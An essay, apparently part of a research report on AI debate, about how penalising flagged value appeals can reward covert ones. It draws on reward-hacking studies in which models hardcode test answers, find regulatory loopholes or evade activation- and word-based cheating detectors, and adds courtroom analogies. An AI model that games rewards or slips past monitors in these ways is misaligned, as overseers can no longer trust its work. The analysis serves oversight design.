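Selective emphasis is harder to catch than loaded language because no single sentence is objectionable. For example, the speed-limit speech cites a 15 per cent fall and misleads only by omitting the comparable roads. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), on misinformation in news, calls this comparative omission, which means leaving out comparison data to make a figure seem more or less important. A referee who has only the speech can't know that the comparison exists.

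Access to the source material solves that problem, but a referee may still miss what was left out. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, then asked what was missing. The best model averaged an F1 of 71 per cent. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into poems instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, similarly found that models reviewing answer keys noticed wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their explanation is that a reviewer can challenge an added answer because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing one unaided.

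The most useful evidence for a referee comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate clinical notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Model judges read the consultation transcript and scored the notes. Across eight judge setups, they scored the flawed copy below the accurate note 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, they did so 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

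In one comparison, letting the judge reason at length raised its score on omissions from 57 to 67 per cent, but its score on additions and alterations also rose, and the gap between the two widened. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that reasoning models tested on news previews noticed more misleading omissions but also treated harmless inconsistencies as misleading. The gap between omissions and other errors may be smaller for human referees. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught both about equally often, though only a quarter to a third of either.

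Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. One version, which flagged a note only when a critical fact was absent, caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete ones. Another version, which did the listing and checking in a single prompt, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both versions missed well over half of the notes with omissions, but each flag from the first names the missing fact, so a person can check it quickly.

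A debate referee could use the same method. In the speed-limit debate, a referee with the debaters' file would make a short list of the injury counts for both sets of roads and see at once that one speech gave only half of them. The referee wouldn't need to decide whether the debater had a moral motive for the omission.

Most files are longer, and a debater with a word limit has to leave things out, so the referee would need to know which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues extended their first version to facts of secondary importance, it caught 59 per cent of omissions but also flagged 36 per cent of complete notes. Models also agreed little about importance without guidance. Two of them reached a kappa of only 0.18 when grading facts, while a different pair given written criteria reached 0.66. In a debate, the two sides may be arguing about which facts matter.

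A debater could also satisfy the checklist by mentioning the comparable roads once and building the rest of the speech on the 15 per cent. In the nearest equivalent among the clinical notes, Fox and colleagues removed a fact from its main place but left a restatement elsewhere. The single prompt caught 4 of these 57 cases, and the version that checked for critical facts caught none. To prevent misleading emphasis, a referee would have to judge how prominent a fact is as well as whether it is there.

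## How a penalty on explicit appeals can reward implicit ones

If a referee catches open appeals more often than covert ones, a penalty on flagged appeals can make covert appeals the better strategy. Whether training then moves debaters from open to covert appeals depends on how much each kind helps them win, how often the referee flags it, and how large the penalty is.

### Goodhart's law when the measured party can react

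The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, the measure contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors. In the extremal form, very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal form, the people in charge break the relationship themselves, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything. In the adversarial form, others with their own goals respond to the measure.

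The goal of a ban on value appeals is debate without them, and the measure of success is how rarely the referee flags a speech. As long as flags don't affect reward, an unflagged speech is probably free of open appeals at least. Once flags reduce reward, training reinforces anything that makes them less frequent, including appeals that the referee misses. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures of this kind, where the regulator's own incentive causes the problem, cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

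Debaters can evade the referee without planning to. If some speeches happen to persuade without drawing a flag, the reward strengthens whatever produced them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but warned that later ones might do so.

A model's measured reward can far exceed its true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model earned reward for surface features of its answers to legal questions. In the second half of training, the measured reward averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03.

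### The condition for a ban to hold

Let W be the chance that a speech wins, F the chance that the referee flags it, and L the penalty for a flag, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The debater's expected reward is then W − L × F. This is the earlier formula r − λv, with a yes-or-no flag in place of a classifier's score.

Plain argument earns the most only if, for every other style the debater could use,

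W(style) − W(plain) ≤ L × (F(style) − F(plain)).

The left side is what the style gains in wins, and the right side is what it loses to penalties from extra flags. Dividing the gain by the added chance of a flag gives the smallest penalty L that deters the style. If a style wins more often than plain argument and the referee flags it no more often, no penalty, however large, will deter it.

The following numbers are invented. A debater's plain speeches win 50 per cent of the time, and the referee flags 2 per cent of them. Open moral appeals win 62 per cent of the time, but the referee flags 90 per cent of them. Covert appeals win 58 per cent of the time, and the referee flags 15 per cent of them.

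With no penalty, the open appeal is best. It beats the covert appeal only while 0.62 − 0.90L > 0.58 − 0.15L, which means L is below 0.04/0.75, or about 0.05. The covert appeal beats plain speech while 0.58 − 0.15L > 0.50 − 0.02L, which means L is below 0.08/0.13, or about 0.62. The debater therefore does best with covert appeals for any penalty between about 0.05 and 0.62.

A designer who considered only open appeals would set the penalty well below 0.62, because open appeals become worse for the debater than plain speech once L exceeds 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14. At L = 0.2, the debater's win rate is still 8 points higher than it would be with plain speech, down from 12, even though the share of speeches that the referee flags falls from 90 to 15 per cent. The penalty therefore removes only a third of the distortion, and the rest is harder to detect.

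These win rates assume an opponent who speaks plainly. If both sides use covert appeals, each wins half the time. If only one side then returned to plain speech, its win rate would fall by the same 8 points, to 42 per cent, so the condition doesn't change. At L = 0.2, both debaters end up with an expected reward of 0.47, compared with 0.496 each if both spoke plainly.

The range from 0.05 to 0.62 depends heavily on the invented 8-point gain. If covert appeals gained only 2 points, a penalty of 0.02/0.13, or about 0.15, would deter them. Average effects in most framing experiments are small, so a 2-point gain is possible, though a trained debater could find appeals that work better than the average.

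### The relevant fact that the debater drops

The referee also flags some honest speeches, so raising L above 0.62 may not solve the problem. Suppose the debaters are arguing about whether a drug is safe, and one of them knows how badly it injured some patients. The injuries are relevant evidence, and a debater who mentions them wins 55 per cent of the time. Mentioning them also sounds like a moral appeal, so the referee flags it 30 per cent of the time.

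| Style | Wins | Referee flags | Reward at L = 0 | Reward at L = 0.2 | Reward at L = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 50% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Open moral appeal | 62% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Covert appeal | 58% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| Relevant fact about harm | 55% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

At L = 0.7, plain speech is the debater's best option and the ban on appeals holds. But the debater also drops the relevant fact, so the judge decides whether the drug is safe without hearing about the injuries. The debater gains nothing by stating the fact once the penalty reaches 0.05/0.28, or about 0.18, so any penalty large enough to deter the covert appeal also deters the debater from stating the fact.

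No value of L makes stating the fact the best choice, because the covert appeal wins more often and draws fewer flags. Only a more accurate referee could change that. If the referee still flagged the fact 30 per cent of the time, it would have to flag covert appeals more than about 47 per cent of the time for some penalty to favour stating the fact. Alternatively, it could keep flagging 15 per cent of covert appeals but mistakenly flag the fact less than about 10 per cent of the time.

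In earlier tests, language models acting as referees showed the opposite tendency. They often flagged neutral uses of moral vocabulary and missed implicit demands. If a referee makes these errors, a larger penalty may remove relevant evidence before it removes covert appeals.

### Evidence that a penalty can move a habit

No experiment has measured these rates for value appeals, but penalising one feature in training can shift a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. They subtracted a penalty for length from the score, and the answers became shorter, as intended. The model also began to express more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its score on multiple-choice questions held steady.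 Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

This result comes from one small model, with four runs at each penalty size, and the word limits in the Gemini debate experiment produced no obvious shift of this kind. Still, the penalty clearly had its intended effect and also created a different problem.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from rewards. No method was published with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show which happened, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. The tester has to examine responses from a model trained under the new reward and measure features that the penalty doesn't target. In debate, that means training debaters against the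 new referee, then checking their speeches for selective emphasis and implied stakes as well as open appeals.

Economics offers a reason to expect such shifts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom in which workers neglect duties their employer can't easily measure. Wang and Huang prove that an AI agent dividing limited effort among several kinds of quality puts too little into those the evaluation doesn't cover. A ban on moral vocabulary leaves fair emphasis unmeasured, so the model predicts that debaters will neglect it. The proof alone doesn't show how large the effect is, and neglecting fair emphasis is milder than learning to exploit unfair emphasis.

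### Retraining the referee

A designer who discovers the covert appeals can retrain the referee to recognise them. If the retrained referee in the invented example flags 60 per cent of them, the penalty needed to deter them falls from 0.62 to 0.08/0.58, or about 0.14, so the existing penalty of 0.2 is enough.

But the condition has to hold for every style. If the debater finds a second kind of covert appeal that wins 56 per cent of the time and draws a flag 5 per cent of the time, it gains 0.06 while its expected penalty rises by only 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. The designer then has to retrain the referee again. Retraining may also increase mistaken flags, because covert appeals consist of true statements, and a referee trained on them may become more likely to flag any fact about people who were hurt.

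The cycle ends when no style the debaters can find gains them more than they lose to the penalty. This is a good outcome if the remaining appeals are no more persuasive than plain argument, or if the referee has learned to recognise a feature that the appeals need in order to work. But the cycle can also end because the referee flags so much that debaters avoid whole subjects.

Statisticians have studied similar cycles under the name performative prediction, where using a model changes the data it is later applied to. A lender's scoring rule, for instance, changes how people fill in their applications. A review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), shows that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data react mildly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures the strength of that reaction, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the model's loss curves,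 and β limits how quickly the slope of that loss can change.

Debaters may react sharply to small changes. In the example, a tiny increase in L around 0.05 switches the best style from open to covert. The theorem also assumes a simpler loss than a language model has, so it offers little assurance here. Even if retraining settles, the result may be poor. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) points out that stable points are generally not optimal. A referee could be well suited to the speeches it receives even though a different referee would have led debaters to give better ones.

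An experiment with regularly revised penalties was more encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write counselling replies and another to write short stories. Every five training steps, a separate model checked 32 responses for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and could add one penalty to a list. Another model checked every response against the list, and each offence reduced the reward by 0.5. The system deleted a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggered it.

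In counselling, the system found 20 habits over 200 steps. The rarer ones disappeared within a few steps of the penalty, but the most common persisted at low rates, so the list tended to grow. One habit was beginning replies with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of replies that began this way rose from almost nothing to about 60 per cent. With the system running, it rose in the same way until a penalty named the habit.

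The revised penalties did improve the replies, and the model finished at 3.80 on an outside test of counselling quality, compared with 3.37 without penalties. Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had found, but this alone did not prevent new exploitation. The debate equivalent would be to retrain the judge to resist known appeals without penalising the debaters.

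These habits were mostly easy to recognise when someone compared many replies. A covert appeal might also be easy to spot if the referee read a debater's speeches together and noticed that nearly all mentioned a child. It would be harder to catch if each speech used a different fact suited to its topic.

### Penalties up to twenty times as large

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether larger penalties keep a model from exploiting gaps in written rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems on subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents and credit cards. Of these, 32 recreated real regulations without the later amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those into fictional worlds.

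A Qwen model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan to score highly. A Gemini model then worked out what the plan would do and scored the outcome. The instructions did not mention loopholes. After each round, the system added a written prohibition against every loophole that had worked, and a plan that broke a prohibition earned nothing.

In the historical cases, the model found the loopholes behind 61 per cent of the real amendments with training. Without training, it found 54 per cent from the same number of samples, so much of the result did not depend on training. In the fictional cases, the model did better without training, at 61 per cent compared with 52 per cent.

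The scoring systems included deductions for bad outcomes, such as 10 points if a platform removed a post and 100 if it suspended the account. Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied these deductions by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20. With larger deductions, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole, but the number it eventually found changed little. Even when the deductions were multiplied by 20, it recovered most of the historical loopholes.

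The condition for a ban suggests a reason. A larger L works only by multiplying the extra risk of a penalty. A plan that stays within the letter of the rules adds little risk, so even a twentyfold increase in L adds little to its expected penalty.

However, the test is weaker than it sounds because a plan's reward depended on its rank among other plans. A larger deduction mattered only if it changed the ranking. The results also count a loophole as found if it appeared even once, so they show that the model kept discovering loopholes but not how much it relied on them by the end of training.

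The written prohibitions are closer to a ban in debate. In five of the historical cases, training continued for 100 rounds, and the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. Later plans often kept the same mechanism but sounded more compliant. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to prohibitions that addressed how a loophole looked but not what made it work. When they asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. It was more reliable when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, much as referees are more reliable with explicit demands.

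However, scores peaked early in most of the five cases, and by the last round the pass rate was zero in four of them. The prohibitions may finally have closed the useful loopholes, or they may have become so many that even a legitimate plan would break one.

### A detector that nearly ended cheating

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result on code in *HACKTRACE*. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems and up to three attempts at each. A program earned 1 point if it passed the visible tests and 0 otherwise. The model could cheat by writing the expected test answers directly into its program. When trained on this reward alone, it cheated in 82 to 91 per cent of its passing solutions.

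The detector, HackTrace, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes code and gives a cheating score between 0 and 1. During training, this score was multiplied by a fixed weight and subtracted from the reward. The table shows results for one version of the detector on new problems. Some of the training problems had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass.

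| Weight of the penalty | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

When all the training problems had correct tests, a weight of 2 was enough to reduce cheating to 2 or 3 per cent.

These results fit the condition well. At a weight of 1, the detector gave successful cheats an average score of 0.89 and failed honest attempts 0.05. A cheat kept 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 points, while an honest failure lost 0.05, so cheating was still the better choice when the model couldn't solve a problem. Reversing this takes a weight above 1/(0.89 − 0.05), or about 1.2. Substantial cheating remained at the two weights below that figure and nearly ended at those above it. With longer training, cheating on the new problems persisted at a weight of 0.5 but also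 disappeared at 1, perhaps because every new problem had correct tests and an honest pass earned far more than a cheat.

A large weight was not enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model with a detector based on the words in its files, at a weight of 10. This detector worked at first, but by step 240 it usually gave cheats lower scores than honest solutions. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing solutions in the second half of training, though most of it came from a few runs. The cheats had lost unnecessary wording that the detector relied on. HackTrace, which was not used to train these models, still flagged 96 per cent of the cheats.

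Another detector worked without reading internal activity. It examined only the finished files, including whether expected answers appeared in the code. Using it as a penalty held cheating to about 1 per cent between steps 140 and 240. A program that cheats by printing stored answers has to contain them in some form, so it is harder to remove that evidence and still cheat. The word-based detector failed because it relied on words that often accompanied cheating but weren't part of it.

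How researchers label examples also affects what a detector learns. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on cheats that had succeeded. When the model was allowed to edit the tests, most of these detectors scored attempted cheats below honest work, because the training data counted failed cheats as negative examples. A referee trained only on appeals that changed a verdict might likewise learn to recognise success and miss the appeal.

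### What penalties did to honest code

Training with one rival detector showed that a penalty can suppress honest work. The detector added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and measured the model's internal activity at that point. At a penalty weight of 10, the average penalty on honest passing solutions reached 1.99 points late in the first 120 steps, almost twice the reward for passing. The share of submissions with no program rose from 41 per cent at step 120 to 90 per cent at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18.5 to 2.2 per cent of attempts.

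The debater that drops a relevant fact faces the same incentive. The detector rated few honest solutions as clear cheats, with only about 3 per cent scoring 0.5 or more. Most of the damage came from low scores multiplied by 10. Training the detector on more complete labels prevented the collapse. Ignoring scores below 0.5 also preserved more honest solutions, but late in training about 5 per cent of passing solutions were then cheats.

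The HackTrace training experiments used only one small model, for at most 360 steps. The prompt also said that recognising the test inputs and printing the answers would count as success. An earlier prompt that only said the tests couldn't be changed produced no cheating in 160 attempts. The penalty therefore suppressed cheating that the prompt had encouraged, which may be easier than suppressing cheating that a model develops by itself.

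Code also gives a detector clearer evidence than debate does. Hidden tests helped show whether a program worked, and a human reviewer agreed with the labels on 97 per cent of a sample. Trained annotators agree less about implicit moral appeals, and debate has no equivalent test for whether a sentence is evidence or an appeal.

The comparison fits selective emphasis best, because that appeal depends on leaving out figures, and a referee can check whether they are missing. The sentence about 300 schoolchildren gives a referee no such evidence, because an honest debater could use the same words. A penalty heavy enough to stop the appeal would also stop honest debaters from using the sentence.

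## Courtroom limits on appeals to sympathy and to punishment

Trial lawyers have worked under bans on value appeals for generations. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, the forum post that quotes the test of relevance, proposes learning from their experience. A trial, like an AI debate, has two opposed sides, high stakes and a fallible human who must decide what is true. Evidence law developed partly in response to arguments that mislead such people. The post suggests training debaters to avoid those arguments or having a mediator remove them. One commenter calls the idea sensible but warns that rules built for deciding guilt may not suit other questions.

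Like the jurors in a jury trial, the judge in an AI debate decides what happened. The trial judge rules on what the jurors may hear and is closer to a referee.

### Weighing relevance against prejudice

American federal courts admit relevant evidence unless a rule excludes it. The broadest such rule is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. As printed in the *2013 US Code*, it allows a trial judge to exclude relevant evidence if its probative value (how much it helps to establish a fact) is "substantially outweighed" by a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury. The word "substantially" favours admission, so the jury hears the evidence if its value and the danger are about equal.

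*§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, from a legal treatise, quotes the drafters' definition of unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis". Harm to a party's case can't be the test, because nearly all useful evidence hurts one side, and a confession hurts most of all. The drafters' notes, reproduced in *Rule 403*, add two practical questions: whether an instruction to the jury would deal with the danger, and whether the party could prove the same fact in some other way.

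These questions work quite well on the speed-limit debate. A referee could exclude the story of the injured eight-year-old because the injury count already includes her. If the debaters disputed whether the roads were comparable, the referee could replace the remark about 300 schoolchildren with less emotive evidence, such as pedestrian counts for every road. A referee applying Rule 403 would consider what a sentence contributes to the argument, whereas a classifier may react to its vocabulary. But the rule doesn't specify how much risk of prejudice a given amount of probative value can justify, so two careful referees could disagree.

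### Putting jurors in a party's place

Other limits are much more specific, such as the ban on "golden rule" arguments, in which a lawyer asks jurors to imagine themselves in the position of one of the parties. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013), the D.C. Circuit explained the ban and described how a lawyer repeatedly broke it.

Five police officers had sued their employer, saying it had punished them for complaining about discrimination. In her closing speech, their lawyer asked the jurors whether they would "hesitate to speak up" if their boss would then call a meeting of the whole office. The trial judge sustained an objection. Almost immediately, she asked whether they wouldn't "think twice" about complaining, and the judge sustained another. She then asked the jurors to put themselves "in the plaintiffs' shoes", and the judge sustained a third objection and told them to disregard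 the remark. She finished by telling the jurors that if they protected her clients' rights, they would "preserve the rights not just of plaintiffs but of everyone".

The jury awarded four of the officers $900,000 in total. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial because the case was close, the remarks concerned its central issues, and the trial judge's efforts had not undone the harm.

The lawyer's first two questions were harder to classify than her third, which was a textbook violation of the golden-rule ban, so she did not simply become subtler with each objection. Her last remark fell outside that ban because it was a consequence appeal, about what the verdict would do for other people. The D.C. Circuit still condemned it, but noted that such a remark might not be grounds for reversal by itself.

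Courts also disagree about where the ban applies. At least four federal appeals courts have allowed golden-rule arguments about liability (whether the defendant is responsible) but barred them about the amount of damages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah made the same distinction in *Harper v. Tveter* (2015), and a law-review comment, *Caudle v. District of Columbia*, defends it. One argument for the distinction is that liability often depends on how a reasonable person would behave, which jurors may work out by imagining themselves in the situation. The officers made roughly this argument, and the D.C. Circuit answered that the legal standard concerns a reasonable employee, whereas their lawyer had asked how each juror would feel.

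### Keeping the sentence from the jury

Courts also restrict appeals to consequences by not telling jurors what would follow from their verdict. In *Shannon v. United States* (1994), a defendant who pleaded insanity wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that an insanity verdict would lead to his involuntary commitment. The judge refused, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal because jurors find the facts and judges impose sentences. It reasoned that information about sentences distracts jurors from their task and may confuse them. A later appeals ruling, *United States v. Carlton Mayo*, applied the same principle to a defendant who wanted jurors to know the range of punishment he faced.

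Shannon reasonably worried that jurors who wrongly believed an insanity verdict would set him free might convict him even if they thought he was insane. The Supreme Court replied that it had to assume jurors would obey an instruction to ignore consequences. It also thought that telling jurors the truth might hurt defendants. The law guaranteed confinement for at most 40 days before a hearing, and a juror who learned this might convict to keep a dangerous man locked up.

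The ruling has an exception that would be useful in debate, which is that the trial judge may have to correct someone who misstates the consequences in front of the jury. A debater who remarks that the council will have the verdict when it votes is hinting that the verdict will settle the vote. If the ban stops the opponent from replying that the council can ignore the verdict, the referee should either remove the hint or allow the reply.

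### Safety rules where sympathy is barred

In 2009, David Ball and Don Keenan published *Reptile*, a manual for lawyers who represent injured people. The name comes from a 1960s theory that the human brain has a reptilian core concerned with survival. A lawyer using the method presents the defendant's conduct as a breach of a safety rule that protects everybody. This is meant to make jurors see a danger to themselves and their community, which their verdict can reduce. The lawyer never needs to ask them to imagine being the plaintiff. Thomson Reuters reports in *What Attorneys Need to Know About Reptile Theory* that critics see the method as a way around the golden-rule ban.

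The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Fitzpatrick v. Wendy's Old Fashioned Hamburgers of N.Y., Inc.* (2019) quotes such a closing speech at length. Meaghan Fitzpatrick had split a molar on a piece of bone in a hamburger. Her lawyer opened the trial with talk of "safety rules that protect all of us", and in closing he warned that "sooner or later a danger is going to claim a victim". He asked the jurors whether they would enforce the rules, and said that finding for the companies would give them a pass.

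Some of this was close to the legal question of whether a reasonable consumer would expect bone in a hamburger. The restaurant's district manager had testified that food safety was its first priority. A referee who struck out every mention of safety would have removed part of the case. But the lawyer also appealed openly to values, saying "shame on them" and telling the jurors that their verdict would echo outside the courthouse. In practice, the method seems to mix permitted vocabulary with appeals open enough to object to.

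The trial judge told the jurors that it was not their job to send a message or to consider the effect of their verdict. They awarded $150,005.64, the lowest figure Fitzpatrick's lawyer had suggested plus the price of her meal. The judge then declared a mistrial, and a second jury awarded $10,000. Different juries can value the same injury very differently, and the first jury had heard only one side's figures because the defence said nothing about damages, so the difference between the awards doesn't show how much the speech added.

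The Massachusetts Appeals Court overturned the mistrial. It agreed, in passages quoted by Universal Hub, that parts of the speech were improper, but it saw signs that the jurors had stayed level-headed. They had deliberated for almost as long as the testimony lasted and had asked to see evidence. In 2021, five years after the speech, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reinstated the mistrial in *Fitzpatrick v. Wendy's Old Fashioned Hamburgers of New York, Inc*. It held that judges must decide such motions when lawyers make them, but only in future cases.

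Pretrial rulings are no more uniform. Temple Law School quotes a 2013 Colorado order, *Hopper v. Ruta*, that banned a list of phrases including "safety rules", "public safety or protection" and "needlessly endangering patients". Bexis (2019), who blogs about product litigation, describes a California ruling that barred reptile arguments as equivalent to golden-rule arguments. An Arkansas court granted a similar ban in 2024 with little analysis, according to Winston & Strawn's *Combating Reptilian Tactics*.

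Other courts have refused to ban the method. In *Aidini v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada declined to ban it on the suspicion that a lawyer might use it, though the court kept the golden-rule ban in force. It cited five other federal courts that had turned down similar requests. ARBD's *The Reptile Theory* (2022) quotes a court that found the theory "so vaguely defined" that it would not have known how to enforce a ban. ARBD also notes that a lawyer who says "patient safety" may now face a motion to exclude the phrase, even if the lawyer is not using the method.

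The most useful model for a debate designer is probably the order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in *Locke v. Swift Transportation Company of Arizona, LLC* (2019). The court allowed the plaintiff to mention safety rules, which were relevant to the road accident, but barred her from asking jurors to use their verdict to send a message, protect the public or punish. Because the order restricted what the lawyer could ask jurors to do with the facts, and not the facts themselves, a debater could get around a similar rule by giving the facts and leaving out the request.

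### Graphic evidence

Trial judges who exclude upsetting evidence assume that it changes verdicts. Experiments support this assumption fairly well for photographs and less well for words. A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that mock jurors convicted slightly more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones. The difference was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs.

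One of the best-known experiments shows the same pattern. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied both the photographs and the written descriptions in a criminal case. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *The Grim Power of Grim Evidence* (2007) gives the conviction rates:

| Photographs | Mock jurors who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Neutral pictures of the crime scene | 38.2% |
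| Gory pictures of the wounds | 41.2% |

These percentages fit groups of 34 people, which would make the difference between neutral and gory photographs a single juror. A ban on gory photographs would have left nearly all of the effect in place. The gory photographs made jurors angrier at the defendant, but anger can't explain much of a rise that neutral photographs also produced.

The effect of gruesome photographs may also depend on colour. *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* (CONCEPT Professional Training) describes a 2017 experiment by Jessica Salerno with 193 people, in which gruesome photographs increased convictions when they were in colour but not in black and white. *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* (Jacobs) suggests giving jurors black-and-white versions, which would keep most of the information. Unlike Salerno's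 experiment, *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making* (Nemeth, 2002) found that highly gruesome photographs did not affect verdicts, although they made death sentences more likely.

AI debates are mostly text, so the results for words are more relevant. Gruesome written detail had no effect on emotions or convictions in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment. But *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making* concludes that verbal descriptions of injuries may encourage conviction, especially when the other evidence is weak. An earlier experiment on gruesome words is hard to interpret because, as the Wisconsin Law Journal points out, its researchers changed the facts of the crime along with the description.

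Statements by victims about their suffering have also had mixed results. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarises a review in which 7 of 24 experiments found that such statements led to more death sentences and 17 found no effect. Five of seven experiments on other sentences found that the statements made them harsher. Only three experiments concerned guilt, the closest equivalent to a factual verdict in a debate. These results fit the modest effects in most framing experiments, and suggest that a vivid line in a debate would usually have less effect than a photograph in court.

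### Telling jurors to disregard something

When jurors hear something improper, the usual remedy is to tell them to ignore it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction to disregard it did not eliminate this effect. Stetson University's *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) concludes from this work that instructions are least effective when they give no reason. It also cites an earlier review that found instructions may backfire by drawing attention to the forbidden material.

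Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, disagrees with the common view that such instructions are useless and thinks they probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. The two positions are compatible, because an instruction could reduce an effect without removing it. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* reports that some jurors overcorrect, trying so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up favouring the defendant.

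Appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, as *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* observes. They have few alternatives, since a lawyer's words reach the jury before anyone can object. In a written debate, a mediator can remove a sentence before the judge reads it, so the second half of the forum post's proposal looks stronger than telling the judge to ignore value appeals. But both remedies require an identifiable sentence to remove or ignore, and a debater who appeals to values through selective emphasis may not write one.

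### Precise rules and broad standards

The forum post mentions lawyers' distinction between rules, which are specific, and standards, which leave more to judgement. The golden-rule ban is close to a rule, and Rule 403 is a standard. A rule is easy to apply, and advocates can learn from it both what to avoid and what they can get away with. Reptile arguments developed within what the golden-rule ban still allowed. A standard can cover a tactic that nobody foresaw, but rulings under it vary from one courtroom to the next.

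The phrase list in *Hopper* was an attempt to turn a standard back into a rule, and it was both too broad and too narrow. It would stop a lawyer from discussing a hospital's actual safety rules, but none of its phrases covered the claim that any family in town could have been in that operating theatre. Because the list was only illustrative, a lawyer who made that claim could still have been in breach, but would have had to guess whether it was allowed.

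Courts combine bans on specific arguments with a general prohibition on inflaming the jury, which still applies to lawyers who avoid the banned arguments. The Utah court in *Harper* reminded lawyers of this when it refused to create a separate rule for reptile arguments. A debate designer could do the same by automatically removing a few explicit moves and leaving the rest to a referee's judgement.

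In training, however, a broad standard may lose much of its advantage. A lawyer who can't predict a ruling has a reason to avoid anything close to the limit, because a mistrial could lose a client the case. Training responds to average reward, so it will reinforce a phrase that gets past the referee 70 per cent of the time if the phrase wins often enough when it does. And if the referee is one fixed model, its decisions amount to a precise, unwritten rule, which the debater can learn by trial and error even though the designer still thinks of it as a standard.

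### One lawyer and ten thousand speeches

An advocate who makes more attempts is also more likely to find a way around the rules. Suppose an advocate happens to use a particular evasive phrasing once in every 1,000 speeches. A lawyer who gives 20 closing speeches has about a 2 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of using it. A debater that gives 10,000 speeches in training will use it about ten times, and each success makes it more likely to appear again. Lawyers partly make up for this by sharing what they learn, as when the *Reptile* manual spread one tactic through the profession. But courts learned about the tactic as well, and defence lawyers started filing motions against it, whereas a fixed referee does not adapt as the debater improves.

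Training also rewards appeals with smaller effects. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, describes rewarding debaters according to how confident the judge is in their answer, so an appeal that raises the judge's confidence from 70 to 75 per cent slightly increases the reward every time. In most civil trials, the same increase would not change a juror's finding on liability, because a juror who is 70 per cent sure the defendant is liable already has to find for the plaintiff.

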